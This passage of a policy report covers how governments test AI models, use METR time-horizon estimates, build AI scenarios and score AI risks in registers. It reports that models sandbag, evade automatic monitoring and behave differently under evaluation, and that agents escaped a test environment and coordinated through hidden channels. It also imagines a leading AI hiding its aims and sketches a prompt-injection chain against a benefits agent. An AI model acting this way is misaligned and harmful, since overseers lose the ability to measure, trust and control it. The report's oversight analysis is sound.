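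Some of the findings went out of date within months. In December 2025 AISI wrote that models still struggled with multi-stage cyberattacks. By May 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. AISI also changed its estimate of how often the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling, from about every eight months to "every few months". AISI has promised regular editions of the report, but a second one does not seem to have appeared in the year since.

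### The doubling calculation

AISI borrowed its way of measuring task length from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by the time they take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's "50% time horizon" as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

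To find that length, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where t is the time that a person needs, H is the time horizon and k controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. With a horizon of 12 hours and an invented k of 1, the agent would succeed on 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

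GO-Science's scenarios report cites METR's figures of about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026. The calculation of the doubling time goes like this:

- 12 hours is 720 minutes, and 720 / 4 = 180, so the horizon grew 180-fold.
- The number of doublings is log₂(180), or about 7.5.
- There are 23 months between the two dates, and 23 / 7.5 is about 3.1 months per doubling.

The 12-hour figure is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026), gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the figure. The doubling time varies much less, from 3.6 months using 5.3 hours to 2.3 months using 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found the same pattern on a larger scale. Varying how METR handles the human times changed the doubling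 time by less than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%.

Starting at 4 minutes creates another problem. Fithian (2026) reports in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Nearly three of the 7.5 doublings fall in that range, so the three-month figure probably makes recent progress look somewhat steadier and faster than it was.

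METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest time horizon, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about a human working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a week means 40 hours, that is only 1.7 doublings above 12 hours, which would take about six months at the new rate. Forty hours is also inside the old confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so the gap between those two models is weak evidence on its own. The 3.6 months is a better planning figure than 3.1 because it doesn't depend on two hand-picked points.

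Models have become harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In May, METR warned that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its task set then included only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version (METR, 2026). In March, correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, according to a separate post (METR, 2026). The November update added much longer tasks.

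### Why task length isn't job performance

METR compares AI with people who are new to a project, such as freelance contractors, and an experienced employee would often finish the same task sooner. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. A caseworker deals with incomplete files and upset people, and may not find out for months whether a decision was right, so a minister who hears that AI can do a week's work can't conclude from METR's results that it could replace a caseworker for a week. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

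The November update included some tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Governments need many new tests, but they can't yet rely on models to invent them.

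A 50% success rate is far too low for paying benefits, but it may be enough for an attacker, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each of ten attempts had an independent 50% chance, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, though. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so repetition helps only with the last group. Even so, a 50% success rate should worry a security official more than it encourages a department hoping to automate casework.

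### What tests miss

A test can only detect problems that its designers thought to look for. The self-replication scores in the Trends Report measure how well a single model does on a set task. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 did so by working together, so testers could have had excellent measurements of each agent separately and still not have predicted the escape. Testers can now add tests of agents in groups, but the next unforeseen problem may be of a different kind. AISI can partly make up for this by reading what models do during tests as well as counting their successes, and by giving some staff time to explore without a set task. Incident reports also help by showing testers what they failed to consider.

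Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The biggest worry is "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly so that testers underestimate it. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to escape automatic monitoring. It also used software to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for unprompted sandbagging, and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform. But in a few cases, models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently.

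This is only moderately reassuring, because the search relied on models writing down their reasoning. AISI has also trained small programs to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These worked well on small models, but both methods became less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task, partly because deliberate failures look a lot like ordinary mistakes, which models make more often on harder tasks. A government shouldn't treat a sudden low score from an otherwise stronger model as good news until someone has found out why it happened.

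### Voluntary access

Britain can test models before release only if companies agree. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic had already offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organisations. It was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to AISI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

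The US dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Until then, Britain's best source of early warning had depended for a few weeks on a US government decision. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

CAISI has the advantage of being in the same country as most of the leading developers. It renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and added ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. One director lasted days and the next a few months. By August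 the center had stopped publishing its evaluations, and Congress was asking why. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could soften its findings, while others hope it will bring more attention and money.

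The White House also finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). More than a month later, it still had not published the text, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Secret tests can still warn a president, but they don't help officials elsewhere in government decide what an AI agent should be allowed to access.

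Both governments say cooperation has practical benefits. The AI Security Institute says that working closely with companies gives it a privileged view of how they develop models and lets it support their safety decisions. NIST adds that the agreements encourage companies to improve their products and are flexible enough to keep up with the technology. These claims have some merit, because a company that wants to help can supply engineers and a version of its model without safeguards, but might provide only the minimum, and provide it late, if it were merely obeying the law.

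The argument for legal powers is that the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer for testing. Narayan himself told Parliament that government cannot rely solely on developers to assess their own risks, yet the voluntary system relies on them to give assessors access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally for relying on verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions. American car regulators, by comparison, run their own crash tests, publish the data and set national standards. Even the Trump administration, which has favoured self-policing, announced in October that AI developers must report security incidents.

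A British law could require developers to give testers access to a model for a fixed period before it goes on sale in the UK, including a version with reduced safeguards. This would help if a company were reluctant, but less if the American government were, because it could still forbid the company to comply. The company could also leave Britain out of a launch, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, and AISI would have no model to test. Legal powers would probably still be worth having, because most developers want British customers, but Britain would also need an agreement with the American government.

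## How governments build and use scenarios of AI's future

Capability tests measure models that already exist, but many government decisions have effects that last much longer than those models. A department that buys a benefits system this year may still be running it in 2036, and nobody can yet test the AI that will exist then. Officials can instead describe several ways AI might develop and check their plans against each one.

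Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has produced two sets of scenarios of AI's future. Officials wrote the first, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly in 2023 for the summit at Bletchley Park, but it wasn't made public until April 2025. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it on 15 June 2026. Because their titles are almost identical, they are called the 2023 set and the 2026 set here.

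### From 32 futures to five

In 2023 GO-Science began by looking for the factors that were both most important to AI's future and hardest to predict. Through desk research and workshops, it identified 27, such as whether AI would learn to improve itself. Officials grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI would become, who would control it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed.

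Some developments were important but not very uncertain, so officials included them as background assumptions in every scenario. For example, they expected the best models to keep improving for a few years and a small number of companies to stay in or near the lead.

Officials then wrote two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty. For example, access could be controlled, with big companies running most models, or open, with many developers and models that people could run on their own computers. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 32 combinations. The Government Office for Science admitted that this two-way split was unrealistic, but it needed a manageable number of futures. Officials removed the combinations that made the least sense, which left 13, and experts voted to help pick the final five. Officials added the detail back when they wrote these five as full stories.

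The experts voted for scenarios that were diverse and interesting, so the final five aren't necessarily the five most likely.

### Which outcomes can't go together

GO-Science removed combinations of outcomes using morphological analysis, a method for problems with many connected parts that are hard to quantify. The analyst checks whether each pair of outcomes could both be true in the same future. If they couldn't, the analyst discards every future that contains the pair.

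Five uncertainties make 10 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, which gives 40 questions. That is more than the 32 futures, but each question is much simpler, and the analyst can write down a reason for each answer. The method saves a lot of work on bigger problems. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each give 15,625 futures but only 375 questions about pairs.

One example is the pairing of open access with high safety. In the 2023 definitions, high safety requires developers to implement safety systems reliably. But people who run a model on their own computer can remove its safeguards, so nobody could promise reliable safety in a world of open access. An analyst who accepts this argument rules out the pair, which removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties each have two possible outcomes (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

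Suppose the analyst also decides that people won't make heavy use of unsafe AI. That removes another eight futures and leaves 16, so two judgements have eliminated half the possibilities.

The second judgement would have seemed sensible in 2023. The experts who advised the Government Office for Science thought that unsafe AI fitted best with low use, because the public and businesses wouldn't trust it. Yet in Take-Off, one of the 2026 scenarios, unsafe AI is heavily used. Governments and companies adopt it quickly because they fear falling behind, and the leading system hides its faults. An analyst who rules out scenarios too confidently could therefore discard the one that most needs attention.

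GO-Science seems to have been careful not to rule out unusual combinations, because its 2023 scenarios included some. For example, experts expected companies to keep tight control of very capable AI, but in the scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers release it to everyone.

GO-Science also had researchers discuss the five scenarios with 32 members of the public. The participants cared most about safety and preferred AI Disappoints, in which AI improves slowly and most jobs survive. This scenario was the first to go out of date. In it, AI still struggles with multi-step tasks in 2030, but by February 2026 agents were completing some software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The 2023 stories also depend on turning points in 2025, and GO-Science published them about a third of the way through that year.

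### What changed in 2026

GO-Science made the 2026 scenarios with AISI and DSIT, rewriting the evidence but keeping most of the structure. It made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because a firm can use a lot of AI without dismissing anyone. It also moved limits on development, such as shortages of chips and data, from the access heading to capability. It renamed "safety" as "security", though that heading still covers whether AI stays under human control.

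The revision seems to have started from the old five scenarios instead of sifting thousands of new combinations. The Government Office for Science matched each new scenario with the most similar old one and explained the main differences:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main changes and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI remains useful even if progress slows, because companies find new ways to use existing models. Adoption falls from 2 to 1, the lowest plausible level. |
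| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | More attention to the benefits of open models. Capability falls from 3 to 1, to show a slowdown. |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Augmented Growth | An entirely new scenario, in which capable AI mostly helps workers. The old one overlapped with Knife Edge, so officials merged the two. |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5, because widespread job losses require many firms to adopt AI. |
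| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1, to reflect uncontrolled AI and an arms race. |

Augmented Growth makes the set of scenarios less pessimistic overall. In 2023, officials had left out mostly favourable futures because most of their experts thought a good outcome would require new policies.

The scores are relative to what seemed plausible when GO-Science wrote each set, so comparing them across sets can mislead. AI Disappoints and Slow Burn both score 1 for capability. But in AI Disappoints, AI usually needs close supervision in 2030, while in Slow Burn it writes nearly all code and handles many routine digital jobs as well as people do.

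The most advanced AI considered in the main scenarios has also become more capable. In 2023, GO-Science treated superintelligence by 2030 as a wild card. In the later Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and speeds up its own development, which is close to that wild card.

The merger also left the 2026 set without a scenario that combines very capable AI with open access. Access scores 5 only in Open Frontier, where capability scores 1, and in Take-Off the main developers have stopped releasing open models. Yet the Government Office for Science estimates that developers release an open model about three months after a private one of equal ability. AISI's estimate was four to eight months. Either delay would be short enough to worry a biosecurity team, which may want to restore the combination.

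Slow Burn and Take-Off are at opposite ends of the scales for capability and labour displacement:

| Uncertainty | Slow Burn | Take-Off | What a score of 5 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 5 | AI beats experts at nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 2 | Many companies and countries compete, and open models are about as good as private ones |
| Security | 4 | 1 | AI acts as intended and stays under human control |
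| Adoption | 1 | 4 | AI is used throughout the economy, with a lot of autonomy |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 5 | AI mainly replaces workers |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 1 | Countries agree on standards for governing AI |

A score of 5 is good for security but bad for labour displacement, so a scenario's total score would be meaningless. The scores are also rough. Slow Burn gets a 3 for access in the main text but a 2 in the annex on changes. A policy team would do better to work from the stories.

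These two scenarios hardly differ on access. A team worried about depending on a few American companies would learn more by comparing Open Frontier with Transformation Economy, where two American companies make the leading systems.

### Testing a benefits rule

In a stress test, officials check whether a policy would still work in each scenario. The example below tests a hypothetical government rule that a human must approve every AI-assisted decision on a benefits claim. It uses the grid of questions from the 2023 set, and the answers are one way to fill it in.

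| Question | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the rule easier or harder to apply? | AI still needs regular human help, and officials understand the work | AI advice is hard to follow, and high unemployment brings more claims |
| Is the rule a success in 2030? | Probably, because officials catch some mistakes | Mostly not, because officials approve advice they can't judge |
| Who gains and who loses? | People with unusual circumstances gain, though decisions take a little longer | Claimants wait longer for a check that protects few of them |
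| What should the department do now? | Give officials enough time and training to disagree with the AI | Add checks that don't depend on an official understanding every case |

The rule suits Slow Burn well. An AI system might miss that a claimant's "lodger" is her adult son, which an experienced official might notice. The main danger is that managers leave too little time for checking.

In Take-Off, people formally approve important decisions but almost always rubber-stamp recommendations they struggle to understand. Unemployment is above recession levels, so benefits offices would be busier. An office with 1,000 staff hours a week for 10,000 decisions can spend six minutes on each. If claims rise by half and staff hours stay the same, that falls to four minutes. An official who has four minutes and a system that was right the last thousand times will usually approve its recommendation.

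Officials should also ask how they would know which scenario is coming true. The department could track how often officials overrule the AI, but a falling rate could mean either that the AI has improved or that officials have stopped checking its recommendations. To find out, the department could secretly insert errors into 100 of the recommendations. Human approval is of some use if officials catch 60 of them, but a formality if they catch only three.

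This test is worth starting now because it would be useful in either future. But it measures only the officials. In Take-Off, the leading AI system is hiding its own aims, and a benefits office could not be expected to discover that. The department could limit the damage by having a separate team redo a random sample of claims without the AI. It could also keep enough trained staff to pay urgent claims if the system had to be switched off.

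The stress test shows that approval alone is too weak, not that the rule is bad. A better rule would also require the department to prove that its officials catch errors. Someone at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most benefits, would be well placed to improve the example, but it is not listed among the departments that took part in the 2026 scenario workshops.

Officials can also use scenarios for "backcasting", in which they choose a future they want and work backwards to find the steps that would lead there. Another use is to test a plan against a sudden shock, such as the failure of a safety policy that everyone expected to work.

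### No probabilities, no new British policy and one date

The Government Office for Science doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. The future will probably mix parts of several, and no detailed scenario is likely to come true in full. If departments were given probabilities, they might also plan only for the most likely scenario.

A department needs some idea of how likely a danger is to decide sensibly how much to spend on it. Suppose a backup system for benefits costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of losses in a future like Take-Off. The system is worth buying if the chance of that future is above 10/200, or 5%. Officials who refuse to state a probability still have to decide whether to buy it, and nobody can see or challenge the guess behind their decision.

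The Department of Health and Social Care made a judgement about likelihood when it adapted the 2026 scenarios. It assumed high AI capability, which may well be right, and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. GO-Science could publish rough probabilities for the three rates of progress in the 2026 set (slower, about the same and much faster), because these overlap much less than the five scenarios do.

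GO-Science also leaves new British policies out of the scenarios. This lets officials test what a new law would add. It also makes the scenarios somewhat less realistic, and GO-Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Departments that test their policies separately could also miss how those policies would affect one another.

The rule against including British policy decisions is also hard to keep. In the Augmented Growth scenario, allies including the Five Eyes countries have agreed on international safety standards. Britain is one of the five, so the scenario seems to include a British policy decision. Officials therefore can't use it to test whether Britain should seek such an agreement.

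Both sets describe 2030, though the 2026 set adds a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario. A shared date lets departments compare their results. But 2030 was seven years away when GO-Science started and will soon be only three years away. A five-year contract signed in 2027 would run until 2032, beyond the period the main scenarios cover. GO-Science could choose a later date for each edition, or tie a scenario to an event instead of a year, such as AI becoming able to do most remote jobs, which would let officials plan for the event without agreeing on when it will happen.

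### Newer forecasts

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence in 2027. The group revises its forecasts several times a year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier.

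The change in November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would rather rely on such AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before November, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In Take-Off, AI reaches that level only from 2029.

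The main new evidence for the forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast depends heavily on an uncertain number.

The group has overestimated the pace of AI progress before. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff in *AI 2027* would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Those dates don't account for slower growth in computing power and staff, or for AI's help with research. Even this slower takeoff would start before Take-Off does.

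The 2026 set therefore still covers the kind of AI that these forecasters expect, but its date may be wrong by a year or more. A department that has until 2029 can run a pilot and study the results before it rewrites its rules, but if it has only until the end of 2027, it may have to write the rules first. The simplest remedy, which doesn't require waiting for a third set, is to treat an early Take-Off as a shock and ask what would happen to each plan if the same AI arrived in 2027.

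Slow Burn, the scenario at the slow end, is also out of date on software. In it, AI completes software tasks in 2030 that would take an experienced person days. As of 2026, METR's latest estimate is already in that range, at a working week with a 50% success rate. Slow Burn is still a useful story about organisations that are slow to adopt AI.

### Canada and the OECD

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, explored AI scenarios in a workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The workshop focused on national security, and its scenarios ranged from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence outside human control. A narrower focus leaves more time to examine specific threats, but a benefits department would probably find the British scenarios more useful.

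The OECD's scenarios for 2030 are based on how fast AI progresses, which could stall, slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate. They are fairly easy to update because new test results are direct evidence of that pace. They are less useful for thinking about who controls AI or whether the public trusts it, which the British scenarios cover in more detail.

The British scenarios don't include one in which AI progress stalls. Even in Slow Burn, AI is substantially more capable in 2030 than in mid-2026. A complete stall looks unlikely at the moment, but some departments are counting on better AI to save money, and they should check whether they could stay within budget without it.

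## How a possible AI risk is scored and entered in a risk register

GO-Science did not have to give its scenarios probabilities, but each entry in a risk register needs a likelihood. Scoring every risk this way lets a board compare the risk from an AI agent with the risk from a leaking roof and decide which to deal with first.

British officials keep risk registers at two levels. National registers cover dangers to the whole country, while a project register covers one system, such as an AI agent that a department wants to use on benefits claims. The same signal can appear in both with very different scores.

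### Writing an entry

The agent incidents of summer 2026 are a good example because the government described them in some detail. On 7 September, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days through a channel their operators never intended. An agent had also used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment.

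Suppose a department reads this just before giving an agent access to benefits claims. "AI agents may misbehave" would be a poor entry, since nobody could tell whether it had happened or who should prevent it. The UK government defines a risk in its toolkit as a potential future event that affects a team's objectives. A useful entry therefore describes an event, preferably with its cause and its consequence:

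| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The claims agent can write to a folder that other agents read. Agents could pass each other instructions there and corrupt payment records, which would stop payments for more than a day. |
| Category | Security |
| Likelihood | 2 (5–20% in the next 12 months) |
| Impact | 5 (more than 24 hours' downtime) |
| Score | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Risk appetite | Cautious, with nothing above 8 unless the board agrees |
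| Response | Remove access to the folder, record every change, rehearse switching the agent off |
| Owner | Head of claims operations |
| Review | 1 March, or sooner if the supplier changes the model |

The toolkit has nine categories of risk: financial, legal, transparency, fairness, accountability, redress (whether people can challenge a result), technical robustness, security, and harm to people or the environment. They work mainly as a checklist. The shared folder looks like a security problem, but under accountability the team should also ask who is responsible for a change that two agents made together. A companion guide, the UK Government's *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit*, covers the unintended results when well-meaning people use AI, which would include officials approving its advice without reading it.

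Likelihood is the hardest field to fill in. All the summer's incidents began in testing or development environments, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan thought that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them, which supports a likelihood score of 1. But the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cyber security standards, so a department can't assume it is protected just because it has passed an audit.

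The toolkit encourages teams to experiment in a safe environment, which helps them estimate likelihood, but only to a limited extent. If an agent completes 200 trial runs without passing a hidden message, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per run (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and a live agent might do 200 runs in a morning. The team also has to choose the period the likelihood score covers, because the toolkit's likelihood table doesn't include one. A 4% chance each year scores 1, but the chance over ten years is about 34%, which scores 3.

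Teams can score impact by looking up measurable harms in a table. Level 5, "catastrophic", covers losses of more than £1 million or more than 24 hours' downtime. If a risk has several possible outcomes, the team either weights them or uses the highest score. Some thresholds are odd for a large department. For example, spending more than £100,000 on training also counts as catastrophic. The table has no row for deaths or injuries, even though harm to people is one of the nine categories, so a team working on a medical or benefits system would have to add one.

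The team then compares the risk with the department's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it is willing to take. The UK government wants departmental boards to approve that appetite, and offers five sample levels from "averse" to "eager". On legal risk, a cautious department accepts only projects with little chance of a successful challenge, while an eager one would go ahead even if a challenge would probably succeed, provided the benefits could be exceptional. The sample levels have no scores attached, so a department needs to add a cut-off, like the 8 in the example, for a cautious team to know what to do about a risk that scores 10.

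The four possible responses to a risk are to avoid it, limit it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. The claims team is limiting its risk, and could avoid it by not letting the agent change records at all. One of the toolkit's examples of transfer is telling users that they rely on the AI's output at their own risk and must verify it themselves. If users have four minutes per claim, this mostly transfers the blame to them, because they have little time to verify anything.

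The toolkit ties reviews to events such as a model update or the end of a trial. It also helps to set a fixed review date, because a supplier may change its model without telling anyone.

### The trouble with multiplying

If the team removes access to the folder and lowers the likelihood to 1, the score falls to 1 × 5 = 5. A chatbot that is almost certain to annoy a few people by giving the wrong opening hours also scores 5 (5 × 1). A manager who sorts the register by score would see the possible collapse of benefit payments ranked the same as the wrong opening hours.

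Putting money on the scale shows how large the error can be. These are the toolkit's bands, using financial loss as the measure of impact:

| Level | Likelihood | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–£50,000 |
| 3 | 20–50% | £50,000–£200,000 |
| 4 | 50–80% | £200,000–£1 million |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million |

Take three invented risks and multiply each probability by the loss to get the expected loss:

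- A 4% chance of losing £10 million has an expected loss of £400,000 and scores 1 × 5 = 5.
- A 30% chance of losing £100,000 has an expected loss of £30,000 and scores 3 × 3 = 9.
- A 90% chance of losing £5,000 has an expected loss of £4,500 and scores 5 × 1 = 5.

The first risk is about 89 times as costly as the third, on average, but gets the same score and ranks below the second. This happens because each step up the impact scale multiplies the loss by four or five but adds only one to the score. The top impact band and the bottom likelihood band are also very wide, so a loss of £1.1 million and a loss of £1 billion both score 5, and a chance of one in a million scores the same as one in 25.

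The toolkit lets teams weight scores, for example if they care more about redress than about money. Weighting a whole category doesn't fix the problem, because doubling every security score also doubles the trivial ones. Making the impact scores rise more sharply from level to level would work better. If the five levels scored 1, 5, 20, 100 and 500, roughly in proportion to the money involved, the three risks would score 500, 60 and 5, which is the right order.

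Another remedy is to send every risk with an impact of 5 to the board, whatever its likelihood. But if the threshold for a 5 is £1 million, the board of a department that pays out billions would soon have a very long list. It could add a sixth level for harm that money and overtime can't put right, such as deaths or a million people going a month without payments, and ask to see only the risks at that level.

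Teams can also record how unsure they are. If the experts' likelihood scores for the claims agent range from 1 to 3, the risk score could be anywhere from 5 to 15, and a single score of 10 would not show that range. A short note on the evidence would also help, for example "based on other organisations' test incidents, none in a live public service". The next reviewer would then know what new evidence should change the entry.

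There is a decent case for leaving the scores alone. A team can do them in an afternoon without a statistician, and discussing why one person chose a 2 and another a 4 is often more useful than the result. More precise numbers could give false precision, because nobody can tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% one for an agent that has been running for six months. The scores will usually put everyday problems in the middle of both scales, such as a transcription tool that mishears names, in about the right order. The UK government also describes the toolkit as a starting point and wants teams to identify possible scenarios "however unlikely they may seem", so a low score is no reason to leave a risk out.

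That defence holds for most of the risks a project team faces, but not for rare disasters, where the score is least accurate and a mistake matters most. A department would probably do better with simple scores and a separate list of possible disasters than with a more complex formula.

### AI in the national registers

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July. It is the public version of the government's internal National Security Risk Assessment. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it contains 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios. Its likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%, so a 4% risk scores 3. Each band is about five times as high as the one below. Three of the five bands are below 5%, whereas the toolkit has only one there, so the national scale can separate a rare disaster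 from a very rare one. The guide shows the risks on a grid of likelihood against impact, so readers can find all the catastrophic ones in one row without multiplying anything.

National and project risk registers use the same words for different levels of harm. In a national register, a catastrophe involves harm such as large numbers of casualties and high economic costs, while in a project register it can be a day's downtime. A score of 5 in a project register therefore doesn't justify a 5 in a national one.

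Each national entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk once officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. In the new water entry, for example, an attacker uses destructive malware to make a water company lose control of its systems, and recovery could take several months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Panels from industry, universities, charities and local bodies then challenge the assessments.

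AI doesn't go through this process as a risk in its own right. Since 2023 the register has focused on acute risks, which are separate events that may need an emergency response (Cabinet Office, 2023). The government classes AI as a chronic risk, one that does gradual damage over many years, like climate change. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, first issued in 2025, assesses 26 chronic risks by a different method.

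In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control. Jarvis didn't promise that it would, but pointed to the chronic risks analysis and to the government's separate AI risk register, which covers national security, defence, the economy and society.

"Chronic" is a fair description of AI's effects on jobs or of people's growing dependence on it, but it fits the summer's incidents badly because they were separate events that lasted hours or days. By October the Cabinet Office was preparing for more serious ones. The 2026 register was probably finished too early to take account of the incidents, but the next edition could include an acute entry on escaped agents alongside the chronic one. Officials would have to decide whether to assess that risk over two years, as they do malicious risks, or over five, as they do others. Agents that escape by themselves aren't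 malicious in the usual sense, but malicious risks are assessed over the shorter period because they change quickly, and AI does too.

AI does affect the acute entries indirectly. At every update, the people responsible for each risk must show how chronic risks such as AI make it worse. The owner of the water entry, for instance, would have to consider whether AI makes such an attack easier. This is sensible, but it can hide a large increase in overall risk. If AI raised the chance of each of ten independent disasters from 0.5% to 0.9%, all ten would stay in the 0.2–1% band and keep the same likelihood score, but the chance of at least one happening would rise from 4.9% to 8.6%. Somebody needs to add up AI's effects across all the entries, and the AI risk register is the obvious place.

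### What CAIRF does

CAIRF, the central team that owns the AI risk register, works on risks that many departments share. It helps departments by preparing common scenarios and mapping the causes of each risk, so that project teams can treat causes as well as effects. Ministers had promised a register covering the whole economy, but little is public about how CAIRF scores the risks in it.

Causal mapping means drawing the chain of events from a hazard to the harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, did this for six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. For a benefits agent, a simple chain might run like this:

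1. The agent's account can open more files than its job requires.
2. A claimant's letter contains hidden instructions.
3. The agent follows them and emails other people's files to a stranger.
4. Nobody notices for a week, because nobody reads the record of its actions.

A department could break the chain at any step. Filtering letters would be difficult because attackers keep finding new wordings, but restricting the account is easy and protects even against attacks nobody has thought of. Unlike a score of 10, the map shows the team where an easy fix would help most.

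A central team can also spot causes that recur across departments. If eight departments send in their logs and six of them list accounts with too much access, CAIRF can design one fix for all of them. The UK government's stated reason for sharing logs is that it should show where causal mapping and new treatments would help departments most.

Departments can choose whether to share their risk logs, so the logs that central government receives may not be representative. The most careful departments probably have the longest logs and are the most willing to share them. A department that has never looked for risks has nothing to send, and central government can't distinguish it from one that has no problems. Requiring departments to send a short yearly return, even if only to say that they found no risks and how they looked, would partly fix this. But it would also tempt some departments to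 write blander logs, which is the best argument for keeping the system voluntary.

### The American assessment

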